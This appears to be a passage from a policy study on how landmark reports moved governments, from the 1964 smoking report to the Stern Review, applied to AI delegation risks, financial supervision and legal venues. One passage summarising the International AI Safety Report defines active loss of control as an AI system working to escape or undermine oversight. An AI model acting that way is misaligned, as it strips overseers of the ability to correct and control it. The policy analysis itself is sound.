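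The committee reviewed more than 7,000 articles, and *Clearing the Air* (LeMaistre, Shopland and Farber, 2024), a history by committee members and staff, describes how it weighed them. The strongest evidence came from 37 studies that looked back at the smoking habits of people who were already ill and seven that followed smokers and non-smokers over time. Before calling smoking a cause of a disease, the committee required a strong link that appeared consistently across studies and fitted what was known about the disease, and the smoking had to come first. It concluded that smokers' death rate was 70% higher than non-smokers' and that average smokers were nine to ten times as likely to develop lung cancer.

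Officials planned the release just as carefully. On Saturday 11 January 1964, reporters received the 387-page report in a State Department auditorium at 9:30 and had 90 minutes to read it before the press conference. They could not leave to file stories until the conference ended. Terry chose a Saturday to limit the effect on the stock market and to get into the Sunday papers. Journalists had leaked parts of the committee's work the previous autumn, but the White House received its copies by hand that morning, so officials and the public learned the full findings on the same day, as Birkland's definition requires.

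The committee wrote that smoking was serious enough to "warrant appropriate remedial action" but did not propose any. A week later, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which regulates advertising, announced that it would issue rules on cigarette labels and advertisements. About six months after that, it had a rule ready that required health warnings on both. Congress insisted on deciding the matter itself and passed a weaker law in 1965. The law required packets to carry a warning that smoking might be hazardous, but it required no warning in advertisements and barred the FTC from requiring one there for several years. The report had helped create the opportunity for regulation, but the industry's allies in Congress had a large say in the resulting law.

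Smoking fell by 15% in the three months after the report's release but by only 5% over the whole year, the economist Kenneth Warner writes in his foreword to the book by LeMaistre and colleagues. Consumption never returned to its 1963 level, and by 2022 it had fallen to 759 cigarettes per adult. Later taxes, smoking bans and advertising limits contributed to that fall, so the first three months are the best evidence of what the report itself did. Polls are less useful because, although the share of Americans who believed that smoking caused cancer rose from 44% in 1958 to 78% in 1968, many other events in those ten years could have contributed.

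### *Silent Spring* and the thalidomide summer

Rachel Carson was a biologist and one of the most popular nature writers in America when she turned to pesticides. The *New Yorker* serialised *Silent Spring* in June 1962, and Houghton Mifflin published the book on 27 September. The book stayed on the best-seller list for 31 months, according to Stoll's *Rachel Carson's Silent Spring* (2012).

Carson's agent expected critics to call Carson a crackpot, so the agent sent advance proofs of *Silent Spring* to scientists and prominent people who could defend it. According to Mart's *Rhetoric and Response* (2010), Carson avoided the role of crusader and repeatedly told interviewers that she did not want to end all pesticide use. By the middle of August, four members of Congress had read extracts into the official record. Kennedy's science advisers investigated her claims and shared many of her concerns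 in a 1963 report. The Senate announced hearings the day after CBS broadcast a television programme about the book, according to the Environment & Society Portal's *The US Federal Government Responds*.

Carson had a receptive audience. The press had turned against pesticides in 1957, according to Epp and Baumgartner's figures, and Mart explains some of the reasons. That year the Department of Agriculture began spraying large areas to wipe out fire ants and gypsy moths, and the fire ant campaign killed fish, birds and other wildlife. Shortly before Thanksgiving in 1959, officials found that part of the cranberry crop was contaminated with a weedkiller that caused cancer in rats. The public was also worried about radioactive fallout from nuclear tests, and Carson explicitly compared pesticides to fallout.

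A bigger rival explanation for the response to Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* is thalidomide, a drug that doctors in Europe and Canada had prescribed for morning sickness and that caused severe birth deformities. In the summer of 1962, Americans learned that Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the Food and Drug Administration, had kept it off the US market. The Environment & Society Portal's *The Power of a Book* suggests that few events could have conveyed Carson's message as well. Perhaps thalidomide deserves some of the credit that usually goes to the book.

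The order of events helps separate the effect of *Silent Spring* from that of the thalidomide news. The first *New Yorker* extract appeared in mid-June, and the *Washington Post* broke the Kelsey story on 15 July. A week later, the *New York Times* reported in a headline that *Silent Spring* had become a "noisy summer". An argument that large had probably begun before the thalidomide news, although the news may have intensified it.

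Thalidomide and Rachel Carson's warnings about pesticides were both well known by Kennedy's press conference on 29 August, so dates can't settle which of them moved him. But when a reporter asked that day whether he would have agencies look more closely at pesticides, he replied that they already were, "particularly, of course, since Miss Carson's book", according to PBS's *Rachel Carson*. Kennedy may have been flattering a popular author, but he had no obvious reason to name the book if thalidomide was what worried him.

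The two stories also led to different results. In October 1962 Congress passed a law requiring drug companies to prove that their products worked, building on a bill that Senator Estes Kefauver was already promoting. The federal ban on most uses of DDT, the best-known pesticide, did not come until 1972. Thalidomide probably made Carson's readers more receptive, but it did not lead to a pesticide law alongside the drug law. A stronger test would be whether officials also reviewed some other chemical, such as a food colouring, that thalidomide should have made just as frightening but that no best-seller had attacked. If they did, thalidomide would deserve more of the credit for the review of pesticides.

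Mart asks why *Silent Spring* didn't achieve more. American farms doubled their use of pesticides by 1994, even though regulators had banned DDT and other potent chemicals. She argues that Carson's moderate tone got her a hearing but also made it easy to avoid larger changes. Reviewers reassured readers that she objected only to the misuse of pesticides, so the government could ban the worst products without addressing farming's dependence on chemicals.

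### A death toll and a price

In November 1999 the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government on health, published *To Err Is Human*. The report estimated that medical errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 people in American hospitals each year. Even the lower figure was more people than died on the roads.

The upper estimate came from a study of 1984 patient records from New York hospitals. Medical care had injured 3.7% of patients, 13.6% of the injured had died, and 58% of the injuries were preventable. Applied to the 33.6 million hospital admissions of 1997, these rates give about 98,000 deaths (33.6 million × 0.037 × 0.136 × 0.58). The lower estimate came from a similar study in Colorado and Utah.

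President Clinton ordered federal agencies to respond to *To Err Is Human*, a 1999 report on medical errors, about ten days after it was published. Congress also held hearings. *To Err Is Human* recommended a mandatory national system for reporting serious errors, but the law Congress passed in 2005 made reporting voluntary and confidential.

Critics argued that many of the patients who died were so ill that better care would not have saved them for long. Rodney Hayward and Timothy Hofer tested this in *Estimating Hospital Deaths Due to Medical Errors* (2001) by asking doctors to review 111 deaths in veterans' hospitals. The reviewers thought that better care would probably or definitely have prevented 6% of the deaths, but estimated that only 0.5% of the patients would have lived for three months or more in good mental health. Because these figures measure different things, a campaigner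 could accurately quote the first and a sceptic the second. Clinton had already acted by the time these criticisms appeared.

The Stern Review of October 2006 estimated the economic cost of a slow-moving harm, climate change. Gordon Brown, then the British finance minister, had commissioned it from the economist Nicholas Stern. Stern concluded that doing nothing would cost the equivalent of at least 5% of global GDP every year, and possibly 20%, while cutting emissions would cost about 1%.

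Much of the argument among economists was about Stern's discount rate, which sets how much a future loss counts today. At his rate of about 1.4% a year, £100 of damage a century from now counts as roughly £25 today. At 5.5%, closer to the market returns that his critic William Nordhaus preferred, it counts as less than 50p. Anyone who estimates the long-term cost of lost skills will have to make a similar choice, and opponents will attack it.

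The government announced a climate change bill two weeks after the review, and the Climate Change Act became law in November 2008. Those dates alone may overstate the review's influence. The campaign group Friends of the Earth had been calling for such a law since 2005, about 400 MPs had signed a motion supporting one, and the leader of the opposition, David Cameron, had backed the idea in September 2006.

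### Telling influence from coincidence

To show that a report caused a change and didn't just come before it, a researcher can check what was already under way and whether the people who made the decision mentioned the report at the time, when they had less opportunity to revise their account. The researcher can also check whether the policy follows the report's recommendations. The Stern Review mainly recommended a price on carbon, support for cleaner technology, and help for people and firms to change their behaviour. The central idea of the Climate Change Act, a legally binding national target, came from the campaigners' bill.

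| Publication | Already under way | Evidence of influence | Eventual policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking report, 1964 | Official warning in 1957 | FTC announced rules a week later, and smoking fell 15% in three months | Warning on packets, 1965 |
| *Silent Spring*, 1962 | Critical press from 1957, cranberry scare, fear of fallout | Kennedy named the book | Ban on most uses of DDT, 1972 |
| *To Err Is Human*, 1999 | Years of research on medical injuries | Clinton ordered a response to the report itself | Voluntary error reporting, 2005 |
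| Stern Review, 2006 | Campaign for a bill, with support from about 400 MPs | Bill announced two weeks later, but on the campaigners' model | Climate Change Act, 2008 |

The Stern Review is the least likely of these reports to have put its subject on the agenda, but it may have helped inside government by giving ministers an economic case for a bill they were already under pressure to introduce.

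Critical articles about DDT appeared in *Harper's*, *Time* and other magazines in 1945, but Mart notes that praise for the new chemicals drowned them out. *Reader's Digest* turned down an article that Carson proposed that year, then published a critical piece by someone else in 1959. Carson raised the same concern unsuccessfully before the spraying controversies but succeeded after them, which suggests that the audience mattered a great deal.

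In *Error in Medicine* (1994), the surgeon Lucian Leape used a New York study to estimate that medical injuries contributed to 180,000 deaths a year, which he compared to three jumbo jets crashing every two days. He was writing for doctors in a medical journal, and no president ordered a response. Five years later the Institute of Medicine, a national institution, drew on the same study and published a lower estimate with a less vivid comparison, but it included a list of recommendations for government. The evidence was largely the same, so the difference in response seems to have come from the messenger and the proposals.

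The weaker effect of Burney's 1957 statement is harder to explain, because it also came from an official and rested on similar evidence. By 1964, seven more years of studies had strengthened the case, and the health organisations that could use it had begun to work together. But the 1964 report also came from an independent committee and was released more dramatically, and two cases are too few to tell which difference mattered most.

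### ChatGPT and the extinction statement

OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and by early 2023 it had 100 million monthly users. The launch drew attention to AI as a famous report might have, because millions of people could test claims about AI for themselves. In *Governance fix?*, Ulnicane examines the first international initiatives on generative AI, which the G7, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development and the British government introduced after the launch.

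*Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), a study of Swedish press articles, found that AI coverage rose sharply from January 2023. Articles about short-term risks increased most, while those about long-term risks increased modestly. Most articles made no main argument about risk.

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a 22-word statement calling on the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority on the level of pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google to speak freely. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 70% of 1,001 American voters polled that July agreed with the same wording. Only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed in a 2024 survey. Neither survey can show that the statement changed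 anyone's mind, because nobody had asked the question before it appeared.

Britain is the best place to look for an effect on policy. Cheung (2025), in *Generative AI, generating crisis*, concludes that the government changed its approach to AI in response to a perceived crisis and the idea that AI threatened humanity. The crisis consisted of warnings about the future, and no disaster had occurred, so this is close to a pure case of a substitute focusing event.

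*From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) includes a timetable that can be used to check this conclusion. In March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, the British government published a white paper calling specific regulation of such models "premature". ChatGPT had put AI on the agenda without changing the policy, although officials had probably drafted much of the paper before they could take its release into account. By June the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had announced an international AI safety summit and redirected towards safety a £100 million taskforce originally meant mainly to build up Britain's own AI capabilities.

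Between March and June, the Future of Life Institute, another non-profit organisation, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and Hinton resigned. Sunak met the three chief executives on 24 May, six days before the statement, and they argued that Britain could lead an international summit. The statement may therefore have given public backing to a decision that private meetings had already shaped. A House of Lords committee had also proposed a global AI summit five years earlier, in 2018.

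At the summit in November 2023, the United States and China signed the same declaration on AI risk, and Britain set up the world's first AI Safety Institute to test advanced models. Sunak still declined to legislate, saying that Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate". In February 2024 his government accepted that binding rules might eventually become necessary. The Labour Party, which had promised some binding rules, won that year's election.

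The change of direction lasted about two years. In 2025 Britain and the United States refused to sign the Paris summit's declaration, and the institute became the AI Security Institute, as Opinio Juris' *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) describes. The institute's purpose also became narrower. The government delayed its promised AI bill indefinitely, according to Queen Mary University of London's *The UK in the AI regulation debate*.

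The choice of threat also affected the response. An institute that tests models for dangerous abilities would not notice that a housing office had lost its caseworkers. In an earlier essay, *Regulating Generative AI Threats and Social Commons in the Public Interest*, Cheung (2024) warned that regulators should not sidestep the "messier and more mundane" effects of AI on how people live together. She argued that earlier technologies filtered contact between people, while generative AI can remove the other person altogether.

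### The International AI Safety Report

The 2023 summit also led to a regular scientific report on advanced AI. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who signed the extinction statement, chairs it. A draft came out at a summit in Seoul in 2024, the first full edition in January 2025, and the second in February 2026. Governments nominate experts to advise on the report, but Bengio and the writers decide what it contains. It summarises the evidence and does not recommend policies.

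The 2025 edition separates active loss of control, in which an AI system works to escape or undermine oversight, from passive loss of control. In the passive kind, people hand important decisions to AI systems and stop supervising them, because the systems are too fast or complicated to follow or because people trust them too much. The housing office is a small example of passive loss of control.

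The 2026 edition added a section on risks to human autonomy, with early evidence that relying on AI can weaken people's critical thinking and make them accept a system's answers too readily. One study it cited looked at Polish doctors who had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI at the same centres, doctors found growths in 28.4% of patients before the system was introduced and 22.4% a few months afterwards. The study did not assign doctors or patients at random, so other changes could explain part of the fall. Even so, it is a published measurement of the kind the housing office lacks.

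The report's official role has mostly been to inform the summits that governments hold every year or so, but that role has weakened. The United States did not back the report, according to Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026), and safety now competes at the summits with promises to spread AI faster. Chatham House still sees value in reports led by scientists, because they can build trust between rival countries. But building trust this way trades off against attracting attention. The 1964 committee was just as cautious about remedies, but it published one blunt conclusion about one product, and a regulator proposed a rule within a week. Bengio's report covers many risks at once, and no regulator is ready to act on passive loss of control.

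### A publication about AI delegation

No publication has yet made governments feel they have to deal with AI delegation. *Gradual Disempowerment* interested researchers, but it gives no estimate of deaths or financial cost, and Kulveit and colleagues acknowledged that nobody had a plan for preventing the problem. The open letter, executives' essays and resignations of 2026 were mostly about the speed of AI development and control of the most powerful systems.

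The House of Lords committee that proposed the summit came close to the subject in 2018. According to Ritchie and colleagues, it recommended a voluntary code under which companies would tell people when AI was used for "significant or sensitive decisions". The government continued to rely on existing regulators. There was little public alarm, and the committee had itself advised that many fears about AI were out of proportion.

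A national audit office could produce a stronger candidate with the planted-error test. In the earlier invented figures, the loss of skills let through 300 more wrong decisions in every 10,000 drafts. If housing offices across the country handled 2 million drafts a year, the same rate would produce 60,000 extra wrong decisions. Critics would object to applying one office's rate to the whole country, as they did with the hospital figures, so the auditor would do better to test several offices before publishing.

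The auditor would also need to publish a proposal with the number. In 1965 Congress chose the easiest response, a printed warning that left companies free to sell cigarettes as before. A minister under pressure about the housing offices might add a line to each letter saying that AI had helped to write it. Claimants would know about the system, but the office would still have nobody who could decide their claims without it.

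## How climate risk entered bank supervision without a triggering crisis

The Stern Review gave ministers an economic reason to act on climate change. Financial supervisors, the officials who check that banks and insurers can pay what they owe, needed a different reason because their legal duty is to protect financial firms and their customers. Between 2014 and 2019 they found one by treating climate change as a source of losses for the firms they already supervised, though no disaster or financial collapse had forced them to.

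### From an insurance report to supervisors' expectations

The first British step depended on the Climate Change Act 2008, which lets the environment department ask public bodies how a changing climate will affect their work. The department used this power to approach the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, according to the PRA's *Climate adaptation reporting second round* (2015). The PRA accepted the request in April 2014.

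It published its answer, *The impact of climate change on the UK insurance sector* (2015), in September 2015. The PRA has two legal objectives for insurers, which are to keep them sound and to help protect their policyholders. It asked 30 insurers how climate change might affect either one. It took the science from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and formed no view of its own. The report sorted the possible losses into three kinds:

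- **Physical risk** comes from floods, storms and their effects on trade. Insurers' annual losses from weather had risen from about $10 billion in the 1980s to about $50 billion, though the PRA thought that growth in the amount of insured property was the main cause.
- **Transition risk** comes from the move to a low-carbon economy, which could cut the value of investments in oil, steel or cement. Companies in exposed industries accounted for about a third of the world's shares and bonds.
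- **Liability risk** arises when people harmed by climate change sue those they blame, who then claim on their insurance. The PRA's precedent was asbestos, which it expected to cost insurers $85 billion in the United States.

Mark Carney, the Bank's governor, presented the argument on 29 September 2015 at Lloyd's of London, the insurance market. In *Breaking the tragedy of the horizon* (2015), he said that the worst damage from climate change would come after the period that the people able to prevent it were planning for. Central banks look about two years ahead when they set interest rates and at most a decade ahead when they consider financial stability. By the time climate change threatened the financial system, he warned, "it may already be too late".

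Carney also chaired the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators from the main economies. He proposed that companies publish their emissions and their plans to cut them, and that supervisors test how firms would cope with a changing climate. The FSB and the G20 group of governments set up a disclosure task force the same year, according to *Climate Finance Regime Complex* (2022).

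The next step came from France. Helleiner, DiLeo and van ’t Klooster (2025), in *Financial technocrats as competitive regime creators*, trace it to frustration with the United States, which turned away from international work on climate change after Donald Trump won the 2016 election. The French Treasury wanted something to announce at a climate summit in Paris. The French central bank invited seven other institutions, including the central banks of Britain, China and Mexico, to form a group called the Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS). *Joint statement by the Founding Members* (NGFS, 2017) announced the network on 12 December 2017.

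The NGFS wrote no binding rules and admitted almost any central bank or supervisor that wanted to join. By the end of 2023 it had 134 members, but its founders kept control through permanent seats on the steering committee. A supervisor in a country with little expertise could use the network's scenarios and its justification for acting.

On 15 April 2019 the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) set out its expectations of banks and insurers in *Enhancing banks’ and insurers’ approaches to managing the financial risks* (2019). Boards had to understand their exposure, include it in normal risk management, use long-term scenarios and decide what to disclose. The PRA listed the existing rules on governance, capital and disclosure that firms should read alongside each expectation. Every firm also had to name a senior manager responsible for climate risk by 15 October (Mondaq, *How Can Your Firm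 Take A Strategic Approach To Climate Change Risk*, 2019). A similar rule for AI would be valuable because it would settle who is responsible for a slow-moving harm before the harm occurs.

### Why supervisors did not need a new mandate

The NGFS's *A call for action* (2019) argues that climate change already falls within supervisors' mandate, because it can cause financial losses and supervisors must make sure that the financial system can withstand them.

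The first step was hard to dispute because losses seemed likely whatever governments did. Investments in coal and oil would lose value if governments cut emissions quickly, and floods and storms would get worse if they did not. Supervisors could also make this argument without taking sides on climate policy. Carney said that governments had to choose the policy, and he rejected proposals to steer lending by changing how much of their own money banks must have to absorb losses, known as capital.

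In 2011 the campaign group Carbon Tracker described a "carbon bubble" in which investors were paying for coal, oil and gas reserves that might be worthless, because most of them could never be burned if governments kept warming below 2°C. Carney later put the usable share at between a fifth and a third. Helleiner and colleagues think the financial crash of 2008 helped the carbon bubble argument appeal to regulators by drawing attention to losses building up unseen.

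*The 'climate shift' in central banks* (Quorning, 2024) credits think-tank experts who had worked in finance and also understood climate science with bringing the idea of climate-related financial risk to central banks. These experts fit Kingdon's description of policy entrepreneurs well. The risk they described matched supervisors' existing concerns, and the remedies were familiar. Carney modelled the climate disclosure task force on one that had improved banks' reporting after the 2008 crash, and supervisors had been running stress tests for years.

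Climate risk entered bank supervision without a climate crisis, but a financial disaster had already created the tools and a receptive audience. No new law was needed either, though the PRA might have started later without the invitation under the 2008 Act.

Even so, the response was unusually fast for a slow-moving harm. Eight years passed between Carbon Tracker's report and the PRA's expectations, compared with about 50 between the first lead poisonings and the first limit on leaded petrol. This fits Jones and Baumgartner's prediction about institutions that can decide alone.

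### What the stress tests found

In an ordinary stress test, a supervisor describes a hypothetical recession and banks estimate what they would lose. In 2021, the Bank of England applied the same method to climate change, giving the largest UK banks and insurers three scenarios that each lasted 30 years (*Results of the 2021 Climate Biennial Exploratory Scenario (CBES)*, 2022).

| Scenario | What governments do | Warming after 30 years | Main result |
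|---|---|---|---|
| Early action | Tighten climate policy gradually from the start | 1.8°C | Lowest overall cost |
| Late action | Wait ten years, then act suddenly | 1.8°C | A recession, with UK unemployment at 8.5%, and banks' climate-related loan losses 30% higher than with early action |
| No additional action | Adopt no further policies | 3.3°C | Banks' loan losses about 50% above normal, and the worst outcome for insurers |

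Firms assumed that the loans and investments they held at the end of 2020 would never change. Banks then examined each of their largest corporate customers and estimated how much it would fail to repay. Keeping the loans fixed probably made the losses look larger, because a real bank would stop lending to failing industries at some point in 30 years.

Late action would cost the banks about £110 billion in extra losses. If that is 30% more than they would lose with early action, the losses from early action would be about £85 billion, and the ten-year delay would cost about £25 billion. That difference is an estimate of the cost of the late, abrupt correction that Jones and Baumgartner described. Carney had argued for acting early because a sudden correction could destabilise markets.

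The Bank judged that firms could bear climate losses, which would reduce their annual profits by 10–15% on average. But the estimates were rough. When several firms assessed the same corporate customer, the highest loss estimate was about ten times the lowest. Firms lacked data on customers' emissions and even building locations, and many relied heavily on outside suppliers for the analysis.

The Bank of England had designed the test to examine how risks might affect firms. In response to doubts about the numbers, it stressed that the scenarios were not forecasts and that the exercise had pushed firms to fill the gaps. That reply is reasonable up to a point, because a tenfold disagreement helps a supervisor find firms that cannot assess their own risks. But numbers that far apart would be a poor basis for deciding how much capital each firm must hold.

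A second objection is that the tests barely changed lending. *Stress Testing European Banks' Transition Risk and Lending Behavior* (De Bandt, Nefzi and Werner, 2026) examines this for the European Central Bank (ECB) test of 2021–22. It uses more than two million observations on new loans to compare the large banks that took part with smaller banks that did not. If the test worked, the large banks should have started charging polluting companies relatively more.

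De Bandt and colleagues found that banks' lending did not change on average, because two changes almost cancelled out. Banks moved new lending among their existing customers away from the heaviest emitters, and they gave carbon emissions more weight in the price when they took on or dropped a customer. A new borrower whose emissions, relative to its size, were one standard deviation higher paid about 0.1 percentage points more in interest. That is €1,000 a year on a €1 million loan, which is unlikely to force a heavy emitter such as a steelworks to close.

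The evidence for the first change is weaker. When the researchers accounted for France's earlier test of its own, the shift among existing customers fell to around zero and the pricing effect shrank. They also had to estimate companies' emissions. All three work for central banks that helped found the NGFS, but they were willing to report a small effect. Banks that completed the most demanding part of the test responded little more than those that did only the simpler parts, so supervisors may get most of the benefit from the simpler parts alone.

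### Whose losses count

Critics disagree about whether supervisors went too far or not far enough. *Beyond market neutrality* (Thiemann, Büttner and Kessler) found that central bankers themselves were unsure whether their mandates covered delivering climate outcomes. Carney's answer was that a supervisor may ask whether a bank would survive a change in climate policy, but may not choose the policy.

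That distinction protects supervisors from the accusation that they make policy without a vote, but it also limits what they can do for anyone outside the firms. In the scenario with no further climate policy, insurers expected to raise premiums sharply for homes at risk. Green Alliance's summary of the results, *Bank of England's Climate Biennial Exploratory Scenario* (2022), reports that around 7% of UK households, or two million homes, could go without insurance. Dropping these customers makes an insurer safer, which meets the supervisor's first objective.

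Carney described how, after repeated storms in the Caribbean, some homeowners could not get private insurance, so banks stopped lending against their houses, prices collapsed and people left. Britain avoided this for half a million homes at risk of flooding only because it created a publicly backed scheme, Flood Re. Supervisors can discover this kind of harm but need a government to deal with it.

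### The reversal in the United States

The US Federal Reserve joined the NGFS in late 2020, nearly three years after the network was founded and shortly after Joe Biden won the presidency. It left on 17 January 2025, three days before Trump returned to office, saying the network's work had spread beyond the Fed's legal mandate. In October 2025 the Fed and the two other main federal bank regulators withdrew the climate principles for large banks they had issued two years earlier.

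The American regulators argued that separate guidance on climate was unnecessary because their general rules already required banks to manage every material risk. The PRA had started from the same premise but told firms to show how they were managing climate risk. A supervisor can therefore use its existing mandate to justify acting on a risk, but the mandate does not require it to act.

Supervision of climate risk has continued elsewhere. The NGFS reported more than 160 members and observers in April 2025, after the Fed had left, and had extended its methods to nature loss. The Prudential Regulation Authority replaced its 2019 expectations with an updated version on 3 December 2025. De Bandt and colleagues report that the ECB has fined a bank for failing to meet its climate risk expectations. EU lawmakers also wrote climate risk into banking law in 2024, with national rules due by January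 2026.

American supervisors adopted their principles and later withdrew them without a vote in the legislature. The European experience suggests a more durable approach, in which supervisors act first and show that a rule is workable, and lawmakers then write it into law, making it harder for later officials to drop. Lawmakers can still repeal it, but only by a public vote.

### What supervisors have published about AI

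Financial supervisors have begun to treat AI in the same way. In November 2024 the FSB warned that financial firms could come to depend on a few AI suppliers, and that using similar models could lead them to make the same trades or mistakes at the same time. It also listed cyber attacks and poorly understood models as risks. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, published a similar analysis in April 2025 that included the use of AI in core decisions such as who gets a loan.

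The committee could draw on a survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how UK financial firms treat customers. Of the 118 firms that replied in 2024, 75% already used AI. A third of their AI uses came from outside suppliers. The three most commonly named model suppliers made up 44% of those reported, up from 18% two years earlier.

The survey also asked how much firms let AI decide. Just over half of the uses involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous. Because the regulators have repeated the survey, it is one of the few official measures of delegation that could show a trend. However, it would miss a bank whose staff approve every AI draft without reading it, as would the measure of corporate decisions that Kulveit and colleagues proposed.

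Supervisors who look at one bank at a time can miss the danger of shared models. Suppose ten banks each face a 10% chance this year of losing £1 billion to a flaw in their lending model.

| | Ten separate models that fail independently | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss for each bank | £100 million | £100 million |
| Chance that all ten banks lose £1 billion together | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 10 |

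Each bank's own figures are the same in both cases. Only someone who knows which banks use which model can tell the cases apart, so a register of suppliers would be a more useful first step than better risk estimates from each bank.

Supervisors' existing powers are weaker over AI than they were over climate risk, because AI suppliers are not banks. Parliament had to pass a law in 2023 before British regulators could directly oversee technology companies that the financial system depends on, and the Treasury must first designate each company. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee complained that the Treasury had not yet designated any. European supervisors had named their first group of critical suppliers two months earlier, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

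### What an AI stress test could examine

The Treasury Committee also urged the Bank and the FCA to run stress tests designed for AI, which neither had done. The climate test offers a model, although its projections to 2050 cannot yet be checked, whereas a supervisor can find out within a month whether a bank's staff can work without a particular AI system.

Suppose a bank receives 5,000 mortgage applications a week and uses AI to draft the decisions. The supervisor asks the bank to imagine that the supplier has withdrawn the model overnight because of a serious error. Staff then decide a sample of real applications without AI, and experienced assessors check the results. If the sample shows that staff could handle 500 a week correctly, the backlog would grow by 4,500 a week. UK rules already require banks to keep important services running through severe disruption, so the supervisor could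 probably justify the test without a new AI law.

This test avoids many of the problems with climate models because it measures what people can do now. It would still miss errors that nobody has found, and a supervisor would have to plant mistakes to test for those. Banks might also train a small team to pass the test, though this would matter less if the team were large enough to keep the bank running.

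### Which AI harms count as financial risks

The three categories from 2015 can be applied to AI. A faulty shared model causes direct losses, much as a flood does. A bank could suffer a transition loss if a court or regulator suddenly banned an AI system it relies on. Customers who were wrongly refused a loan could sue the bank, which creates liability.

The argument that losses would come either way applies less well to AI. Climate change exposes a firm to storms if governments do nothing and to falling asset prices if they act. With AI, a bank can reasonably hope that the system works, nobody bans it and profits rise. Supervisors would therefore have to show that a loss is plausible, without a body of agreed science like the one the PRA relied on. The International AI Safety Report could become a partial substitute, but it does not estimate what banks would lose.

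Some harms from AI delegation never reach a bank's accounts at all.

| Harm | How it could cause a financial loss | What a financial supervisor could do |
|---|---|---|
| Many banks rely on one flawed model | They lose money at the same time | Require a register of models and test for shared failures |
| Bank staff can no longer decide loans unaided | The bank cannot lend if the system fails | Require enough trained staff |
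| AI reduces many workers' pay | Borrowers fall behind on their mortgages | Test banks against a fall in wages |
| The housing office can no longer check its decisions | Little or none for banks, because the state and the claimants bear the cost | Nothing directly |
| The state needs its citizens' work and taxes less, and they lose influence over it | None that a bank would have to record | Nothing |

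The third row could produce a perverse result. A bank that expects AI to cut translators' pay, for example, can protect itself by refusing them mortgages. The bank would look safer to its supervisor, just as an insurer would after it stopped covering homes near a river, but the translators would be worse off before AI had taken any of their work. Preventing this would require an equivalent of Flood Re for wages, which only a government could provide.

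Loss of civic influence is even harder to treat as a financial risk. Kulveit and colleagues thought it could come with fast growth, which would be good for lenders. A monetary estimate of the harm would also leave out the part that matters, because a citizen whose vote counts for less has not lost anything a bank could record as a cost.

The housing office falls between these cases. Its staff could lose the same skills as the bank's mortgage team by using the same supplier's software, but the Bank of England would have authority only over the bank. Still, if a supervisor published evidence that mortgage staff could no longer work without AI, an auditor or a claimants' lawyer would have a good reason to ask the housing ministry whether its caseworkers still could.

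## Taking low-profile AI risks to courts, agencies and standards bodies

Financial supervisors could act on climate change because they already had authority over banks and insurers. Judges, consumer and privacy regulators, and technical standards committees also have powers that cover some delegation to AI. They are attractive to anyone trying to raise a slow-moving risk because they don't have to wait for the subject to become popular.

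### Why advocates change venues

A policy venue is an institution with authority to decide an issue. Venues are central to Baumgartner and Jones's account of how policy monopolies collapse. Legislators, judges and regulators answer to different people and apply different tests, so a proposal that fails in one venue may succeed in another. In *Venue Shopping, Political Strategy, and Policy Change*, Pralle (2003) uses "venue shopping" to mean the search for the most promising venue.

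The American ban on DDT came after the issue moved to the courts and a new agency. *Silent Spring* made pesticides a national issue in 1962, but the Department of Agriculture both regulated them and encouraged farmers to use them. In 1966 a lawyer and a group of scientists on Long Island sued a mosquito control commission over its DDT spraying, and the next year they founded the Environmental Defense Fund. The new EPA took over responsibility for pesticides in December 1970. Weeks later a federal appeals court ordered the agency to begin proceedings against DDT, and the EPA banned most uses in 1972.

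A legislature can ignore an issue indefinitely, but a court has to answer anyone who brings a valid claim, and a regulator may have a legal duty to write a rule. Getting a decision is also easier because fewer people have to agree.

Groups can also build strength by changing venues. Ley and Weber (2015), in *The adaptive venue shopping framework*, studied how new environmental groups choose where to campaign. The first venue gives a group resources and teaches it what works, and the group then moves to another. A group of housing benefit claimants might start with a few appeals to a tribunal, obtain the housing benefit office's records that way, and take them to a regulator.

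Anyone can use this tactic, though. Yue and Wang (2023), in *Policy Learning in Nascent Industries' Venue Shifting*, describe how companies use one venue to veto or change restrictive rules made in another. Pralle (2006), in *The "Mouse That Roared"*, a study of Canadian campaigns against lawn pesticides, writes that advocates also try to keep issues out of venues they dislike, and that moving an issue can backfire. For example, a lost court case can leave a precedent that blocks later claims.

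Some evidence from Germany shows how far venues differ over AI. Researchers coded 1,035 statements about AI from two newspapers, the federal parliament and a government consultation, covering November 2017 to November 2019. Technology, business and education ranked high in all three venues. Labour ranked high in parliament and the consultation, while civil rights and health were more prominent in the newspapers. The venues differed more on remedies. Regulation was one of the two leading remedies in the newspapers and the consultation, but members of parliament talked mostly about investment and about information and education.

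Someone proposing a minimum number of trained caseworkers would probably have been received better in the consultation than in parliament. But the study measured only what people talked about, included no court or regulator, and predates ChatGPT. The priorities in parliament and the newspapers also seemed to be converging by the end of the study period. If that is typical, the choice of venue matters most while an issue is new.

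### What a claimant has to prove

A lawsuit needs a specific person with a specific loss, so a suit over harm spread thinly across many people can fail at several points. For example, a claimant might sue the housing office because its staff can no longer check the AI system.

| Stage | What the claimant needs | How the housing office case might go |
|---|---|---|
| Injury | A loss that the law recognises | An underpaid claimant has one. The loss of skills injures nobody in particular |
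| Standing | A personal stake in the dispute | Only people with wrong decisions could sue, and many don't know that theirs is wrong |
| Causation | Proof that the defendant's conduct probably made the difference | A skilled caseworker might have missed the same error |
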